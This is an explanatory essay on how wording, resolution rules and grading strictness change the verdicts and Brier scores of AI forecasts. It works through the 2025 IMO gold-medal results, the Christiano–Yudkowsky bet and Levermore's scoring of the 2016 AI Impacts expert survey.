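Organisers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing a rule before the benchmark changes. Costa wants forecasts to state the exact model, harness, tools, judge and computing budget, along with the benchmark version and the method for linking it to later ones. For the invented bookkeeping test, an extra clause might read:

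> If the makers of LedgerTest correct or remove exercises, the resolver rescores the saved answers on the exercises that are the same in both versions and publishes this score alongside the score on version 1.0. If at least 200 exercises are the same, the score on those exercises decides the question. Otherwise, the administrators annul the question.

Under this clause, removing exercises can make the 85% threshold easier to reach. Suppose the makers remove 60 faulty exercises on which people and machines both did badly. The remaining 240 are easier on average. The threshold came from accounting students' scores, so the resolver should rescore their answers on the same 240 exercises. If the students' average rises to 91%, the system should have to reach 91% as well.

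## How wording and strictness change the verdict

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Several people had forecast this or something close to it, each with their own conditions. Their forecasts are all judged against the same result, so any differences in the verdicts come from the wording. A 2016 survey of AI researchers can show the effect of strictness, because readers have judged the same wording more or less strictly.

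### Who graded the gold medals

Contestants at the olympiad get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The threshold for gold in 2025 was 35. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both companies' systems solved Problems 1 to 5, missed Problem 6 and scored exactly 35.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
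|---|---|---|
| System | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | An unreleased experimental language model |
| Who graded it | The olympiad's own coordinators | Three former medallists, who had to agree |
| Conditions | Human time limits, general hints on olympiad problems and a collection of good solutions | Two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet |
| Announced | 21 July | 19 July |

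The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI's score came from graders who worked with the company, though OpenAI published the proofs so that others could look for mistakes. Both systems scored exactly at the gold threshold, so losing a single point would have meant silver instead of gold. Google's result is enough to confirm a forecast that *some* AI would reach gold, but a forecast that OpenAI would do so depends on whether the official coordinators would also have given full marks to all five proofs.

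The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between AI systems and human contestants. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, lets them work together, submits only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdraws the team if nobody does well. Students who couldn't reliably win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these conditions. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result if the company had not disclosed its method beforehand.

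Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* cites a difficulty scale that rates the missed problem "brutal", a rating shared by only two other olympiad problems since 2000. Problem 3 is usually hard too, but this one was comparatively easy, and over 15% of contestants solved it. The results therefore show only that AI's ability lies somewhere in the wide range between medium and brutal problems. Epoch AI argues that solving the easier five mainly showed better reliability, and that missing the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

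### One result under eight wordings

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute counts July 2025 as the answer and reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%.

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) adds the condition that the AI be open source. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* quotes part of the question's criteria, which say that an AI must reach a gold-medal score on the most recent olympiad, so that it can't have seen the problems in training. The two people who made the bet copied these conditions but dropped the open-source requirement.

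The *IMO Grand Challenge*, a public challenge to AI researchers, has stricter rules. According to a second-hand account on Manifold's prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the system receives the problems in a formal language and must write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The system must also be open source. About two months before the contest, OpenAI declined an invitation to a Lean version of the olympiad because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language.

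The best-documented forecast is a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16% that an "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" in one of the years 2022 to 2025. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads.

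| Forecast or challenge | Did the July 2025 results fulfil it? | The deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament: the year AI wins gold | Yes | A gold-level score was enough |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky: gold | Yes | The developer could keep the system private |
| Christiano: the hardest problem | No | Both systems missed Problem 6 |
| IMO Grand Challenge | No | Open source, and proofs in Lean |
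| Metaculus: open-source AI | No | Open source |
| Metaculus: publicly available language model | Not by the two announced systems | Public availability |
| The $500 bet | Yes | It had dropped the open-source condition |
| A reader's forecast under the $500 bet: gold without training on contest problems | Not by Google's system | Google had supplied solutions to earlier problems |

The forecast about a publicly available model is hard to settle. Another team claimed to have obtained five correct solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had already released, by adding many steps around the model. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* mentions the claim but doesn't verify it. A resolver would have to find out how much those steps helped and whether the team designed them after seeing the problems.

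Forecasters seem to have accounted for the extra conditions. Just before the 2025 olympiad, the estimates shown on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) were January 2026 for a publicly available language model and June 2026 for an open-source AI. Forecasters expected the open-source condition to be met about five months later. Metaculus kept the open-source question open after the July results, with an estimate of August 2026.

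### How Christiano's rules settled the bet

The sentence that Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on left a lot unsaid. Before the 2025 olympiad, Christiano set out on Manifold how he would decide whether he had lost:

- The system could write its proofs formally or in ordinary language. It could also produce many candidate proofs, as long as it chose the final one itself.
- A company could grade its own system, and he would accept its conclusion if it looked defensible.
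- The system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours.
- The company had to choose its system before seeing the problems. It couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best, though a hundred companies could each try once.

Under the rule on self-grading, OpenAI's result could have settled the bet without Google's. The rule on separate companies also deals with one of Tao's concerns. If nine companies fail without reporting it and a tenth succeeds, that success is poor evidence that AI systems can usually do this, but the bet was only about whether any system could.

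The time limit could have decided the bet in 2024. That year a system from Google scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, but *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International* quotes the company as saying that some problems took up to three days. If the system had scored gold at that speed, it would have fulfilled a forecast that AI would "get a gold-medal score" but failed the time limit in Christiano's rules.

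The deadline was less clear. Yudkowsky spoke of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before that year's olympiad. Christiano would have raised his probability from 8% to 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and by much more if they could attempt any past olympiad at any time. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on a late attempt, the two of them "just weren't predicting the same event". The July announcements came early enough to satisfy both readings.

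The Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source, which could have reversed the verdict. Yudkowsky noticed this requirement in 2021, called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and based his forecast on technical capability instead. Christiano's summary refers to the "time controls etc." of the Grand Challenge, and a literal reader could argue that "etc." includes open source, but neither man read it that way. A comment under Christiano's post reports that the Manifold market resolved Yes, with Christiano confirming the result.

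Under the procedure Christiano had written for his forecast, the hardest problem was Problem 6, unless that was geometry, or Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 algebra. In 2025 Problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted, and both systems had missed it. Christiano was wrong about gold, which he had given an 8% chance, but right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest problem. He had written in 2022 that a gold medal without the hardest problems would change his views less. Cotra judged that AI had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad, but that was a year too late for this forecast. Any perfect score a company reports from 2026 rests on the company's own account unless the olympiad's coordinators graded it, as they did for Google in 2025.

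Winning gold and solving the hardest problem are different targets, partly because gold depends on which problems come up. Christiano thought that a more traditional theorem-proving program might solve the easiest problem of each day, as well as geometry and a few other standard types, and that this would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. If such a program had existed for three olympiads, and its results were independent from year to year, its chance of at least one gold would be between 1 − 0.9³ = 27% and 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. A forecast of gold "in any year up to 2025" can therefore come true with much less ability than a forecast of gold in one named year.

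### What one clause does to the score

Christiano and Yudkowsky also agreed in advance on what the bet was worth. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one *bit* of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit:

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13

If the question had required open source, Christiano would have gained 0.13 bits instead of losing one. He cautioned that neither man had thought very carefully about the question, so even a full bit should not change anyone's opinion of them much.

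The same clause would change the tournament's scores even more. Under the institute's verdict, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84. If the question had required an open-source system and none had reached gold by the deadline, the scores would be 0.0005 and 0.007, both almost perfect, with the superforecasters ahead. Both groups would probably have given the harder question lower probabilities. But a critic who added the condition afterwards and kept the old probabilities could make one of the tournament's worst forecasts score among its best.

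Measuring distance doesn't avoid the problem. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a series of median forecasts for when an AI would win gold:

| When people forecast | Median forecast | Error if the answer is 2025 | Error if the answer is 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 18 years late | 17 years late |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 4 years late | 3 years late |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 3 years late | 2 years late |
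| July 2024 | 2026 | 1 year late | None |

The last column shows the result if the question required an open-source system and one first reached gold in 2026. That requirement makes little difference to the 2021 forecast, which was far too late on any reading, but whether the 2024 forecast was wrong depends on it.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers how many years until each of 32 narrow tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. As in the group's later survey, a task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged the results in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey.

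Levermore couldn't directly observe whether a laboratory could have done each task, so he checked whether an AI had publicly done it. Since "feasible" allows a year for the work, he compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AIs had publicly done by a year later. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met, with a 90% interval from 7 to 15. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

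His method probably undercounts feasible tasks. The researchers gave *Angry Birds* a 90% chance of being feasible within six years. Nobody had publicly beaten the best human players, but laboratories had shown little interest in trying. In a discussion with readers, Levermore estimated a 40–50% chance that laboratories would have achieved two of four neglected milestones, including *Angry Birds* and folding laundry, if they had tried a year earlier. He gave this guess little weight and didn't use it in the score.

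Levermore needed one probability for each milestone to calculate a Brier score. The researchers had given only three dates per milestone, so he rounded down to the last probability whose date had passed, or up to 10% if none had. The median forecast for telephone fundraising, for example, was 10% after three years, 50% after six and 90% after ten. After five and a half years, the forecast must have been close to 50%, but he scored it as 10%.

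Rounding produced 24 forecasts of 10%, seven of 50% and one of 90%. These imply 6.8 expected successes, fewer than the nine he thought the researchers had expected. The rounding therefore made the researchers look more pessimistic about AI than they were.

In the revised edition, Levermore gives a score of 0.21, which anyone can reproduce from his table of verdicts:

| Probability used | Verdict | Milestones | Error for each | Total |
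|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not met | 18 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 10% | Met | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 50% | Either | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | Met | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, and 6.80 / 32 = 0.2125. The six milestones that the researchers thought unlikely account for over 70% of the total, so most of the score depends on whether those six verdicts are right.

A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but only slightly better than the 0.22 that someone would have scored by expecting nine successes and giving every milestone the same 28%. Levermore thought the researchers had shown some skill in predicting which tasks would come first, partly because randomly reassigning their dates to the milestones gave 0.31. But that figure came from a single random draw. Under his rounding rule, the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27, so the evidence of skill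 is weaker than his comparison suggests.

### Why one edition gives 0.19 and the other 0.21

An earlier edition of Levermore's article gives the researchers a Brier score of 0.19, with the same 10 milestones met. The score differs because he changed two verdicts after readers objected.

The survey's *StarCraft* milestone was to beat the best human players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players, but not the very best under fair conditions. Levermore first counted the milestone as met, then changed it to not met. He made the opposite change for a milestone about explaining how a machine plays a game, after a reader said that ChatGPT explained its chess moves well until it began making impossible ones. Levermore played Scrabble with ChatGPT, found its explanations good and was just about convinced.

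The changes left the number of milestones met at 10 of 32 but raised the total error from 6.00 to 6.80 and the average from 0.1875 to 0.2125. The *StarCraft* forecast was 50%, so its error is 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met. The forecast for explaining a game was 10%, so changing the verdict to met raised its error from 0.01 to 0.81.

Readers questioned several other verdicts too:

| Milestone | Probability used | Final verdict | What a reader could object | Effect of reversing it |
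|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best *StarCraft* players | 50% | Not met | AlphaStar might have won without the limits on its speed | None |
| Sort very large lists efficiently | 50% | Met | The survey specified a type of neural network | None |
| Write good Python code | 10% | Met | The system had seen similar code in training | −0.025 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 10% | Met | It might do worse with noise and accents | −0.025 |
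| Explain how it plays a game | 10% | Met | A few games can't show that it works for any game | −0.025 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person | 10% | Not met | ChatGPT did well in a reader's quick tests | +0.025 |
| Get high marks for a school essay | 10% | Not met | Essays are a typical use of ChatGPT | +0.025 |

The Python dispute was about the meaning of "given". The milestone described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists undergoing *quicksort*, a standard sorting method. OpenAI's Codex could write such a program, but it had trained on public code that included quicksort. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought this disqualified it. Levermore replied that "given" referred to what the system receives when someone uses it. He pointed out that the *StarCraft* milestone also used the phrase "given a video of the screen", which surely didn't mean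 the system couldn't practise on anything else.

Both readings are reasonable. Under Levermore's, the milestone tests whether AI can write useful short programs, while under Stein-Perlman's it tests whether AI can work out an algorithm it has never seen. Stein-Perlman raised a similar objection to the sorting milestone but later deferred to Levermore, whose evidence in that case was a fast sorting method that didn't use a language model.

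The verdict on the essay milestone also depended on the cut-off date. Levermore found no public case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT getting high marks, and one teacher had graded two of its history essays as below average. He later agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot passed, but thought it had come out too late to count. He still considered it reasonable to include Bing, because OpenAI had obviously built the underlying model before the cut-off. Including it would have given 11 milestones met and a score of 0.24.

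### How far one verdict can move a score

All the changes in the last column of the table follow from one formula. If *f* is the stated probability and *N* is the number of forecasts, changing a verdict from not met to met changes the average Brier score by:

((1 − f)² − f²) / N = (1 − 2f) / N

Changing the verdict on a milestone from missed to met raises the score by 0.8 / 32 = 0.025 if the forecaster gave it 10%. Three such changes would raise Levermore's score from 0.2125 to 0.2875, which is clearly worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. The same change has no effect on the score for a milestone given 50%, and it lowers the score by 0.025 for one given 90%, because the forecaster expected success.

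A scorer with limited time can use the formula to decide which disputes to investigate. Levermore's readers put considerable effort into AlphaStar, although that verdict couldn't affect the score. The transcription verdict could change the score by as much as the whole difference between his two editions, and one careful test in noisy conditions might have settled it.

Strictness also matters more when all the doubtful forecasts lie on the same side of 50%. If half were at 10% and half at 90%, more lenient judging would raise some errors and lower others by the same amount. In the 2016 survey, the doubtful forecasts were at 10% or 50%, so lenient judging could only raise the researchers' average error. Each verdict also has more weight when there are fewer questions. Changing the verdict on a 10% forecast moves the average by 0.025 over 32 questions, but by 0.2 over four.

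Changing a verdict shifts the gap between two forecasters' errors on that question by twice the difference between their probabilities. Christiano and Yudkowsky were eight percentage points apart, so changing the verdict on gold shifts the gap by 0.16. If they had both said 8%, changing the verdict would have greatly changed their scores without affecting their ranking.

### Whether slower or faster forecasts would have done better

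Levermore also tested whether the researchers would have scored better if all their dates had been later or earlier. The last column of this table applies his stated rounding rule to the years and verdicts printed in the revised edition:

| Forecasts | Earlier edition | Revised edition | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
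| As the researchers made them | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The summaries of both editions differ from these figures by 0.01 in places. The treatment of very low probabilities makes a larger difference. Levermore describes rounding anything below the 10% mark up to 10%, but scoring it as zero gives his figure of 0.27 for the slowest forecasts. This choice barely changes the researchers' own score. The published figures for the faster forecasts are harder to reproduce.

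The original dates score best in all three columns, which supports Levermore's conclusion that the researchers had judged the speed of AI progress about right. But the recalculated margins are only 0.03 to 0.04 for the largest shifts, and changing two verdicts can move a score by 0.05. Levermore described his article as a quick blog post that had not gone through his organisation's usual checks.

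AI Impacts' wording also affected the forecasts. It asked some researchers for the year by which a task would have a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year. The median researcher gave AI an even chance of getting a song into the top 40 within ten years when asked for a year, but a 27.5% chance when asked for a probability. The first forecast would get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not AI had managed it by 2026, while the second would get 0.53 if it had and 0.08 if it hadn't. Levermore compared the two wordings for ten tasks and found that asking for a probability gave later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and no difference for three. Anyone scoring the ten-year forecasts needs to say which wording they used.

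AI Impacts asked about the milestones again in 2022. The median time until AI had an even chance of reaching a milestone had fallen from ten years to about five for producing a top-40 song, and from ten to about three for answering open-ended questions well. Yet Levermore believed AI had already met several milestones that the median respondent still placed in the future. He and one of his readers took this as a sign that the respondents didn't know about recent developments. But the respondents may have had a stricter standard for calling a task feasible, such as requiring a system to do it reliably. The difference matters for his scoring, because if researchers in 2016 also had a stricter standard in mind, some of his 10 successes shouldn't count.

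### Reporting a range of scores

A single Brier score hides all these choices, but a scorer can show their effect by judging the whole list two more times. The strict version here rejects sorting, Python, transcription and explaining a game. The lenient version accepts Levermore's 10 successes and adds *StarCraft*, translation and the school essay. Each version applies to the shifted forecasts as well, using the same rounding rule:

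| | Strict | Levermore | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones met | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Forecasts 1.5 times later | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Forecasts as made | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Forecasts 1.5 times sooner | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The researchers do much better than the 0.25 baseline on the strict verdicts and slightly worse on the lenient ones. Their forecasts would have done practically as well on strict verdicts if shifted to be 1.5 times slower, and slightly better on lenient verdicts if shifted to be 1.5 times faster. Levermore's finding that the researchers had the pace about right is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but the data can't rule out that they were somewhat too fast or too slow.

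It would be a mistake to build such a range by choosing whichever verdicts give the best and worst scores. For a milestone given 90%, a strict verdict makes the forecaster look worse, while for one given 10% it makes them look better. A scorer who always picks the kinder verdict is being strict about some forecasts and lenient about others. The judge should settle each standard first, apply it to every milestone and only then calculate the score. One way to report the result would be:

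The Brier score is 0.21, with 10 of 32 milestones met. It is 0.14 on strict verdicts (6 met) and 0.26 on lenient ones (13 met). The list below gives the seven disputed verdicts and the reasons for them.

This range covers only disagreements about verdicts. It leaves out the error from rounding the probabilities and the uncertainty from having a small sample of 32 milestones, so it isn't a confidence interval.

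A range of scores is less useful for a single forecast when the question contains a disputed clause. For the tournament's olympiad question, the superforecasters' score would run from 0.0005 to 0.95, almost the whole scale, and the midpoint would match the score under neither reading. It is better to print two questions, one about any AI system and one about an open-source system, and to score the forecasters only on the one they answered.
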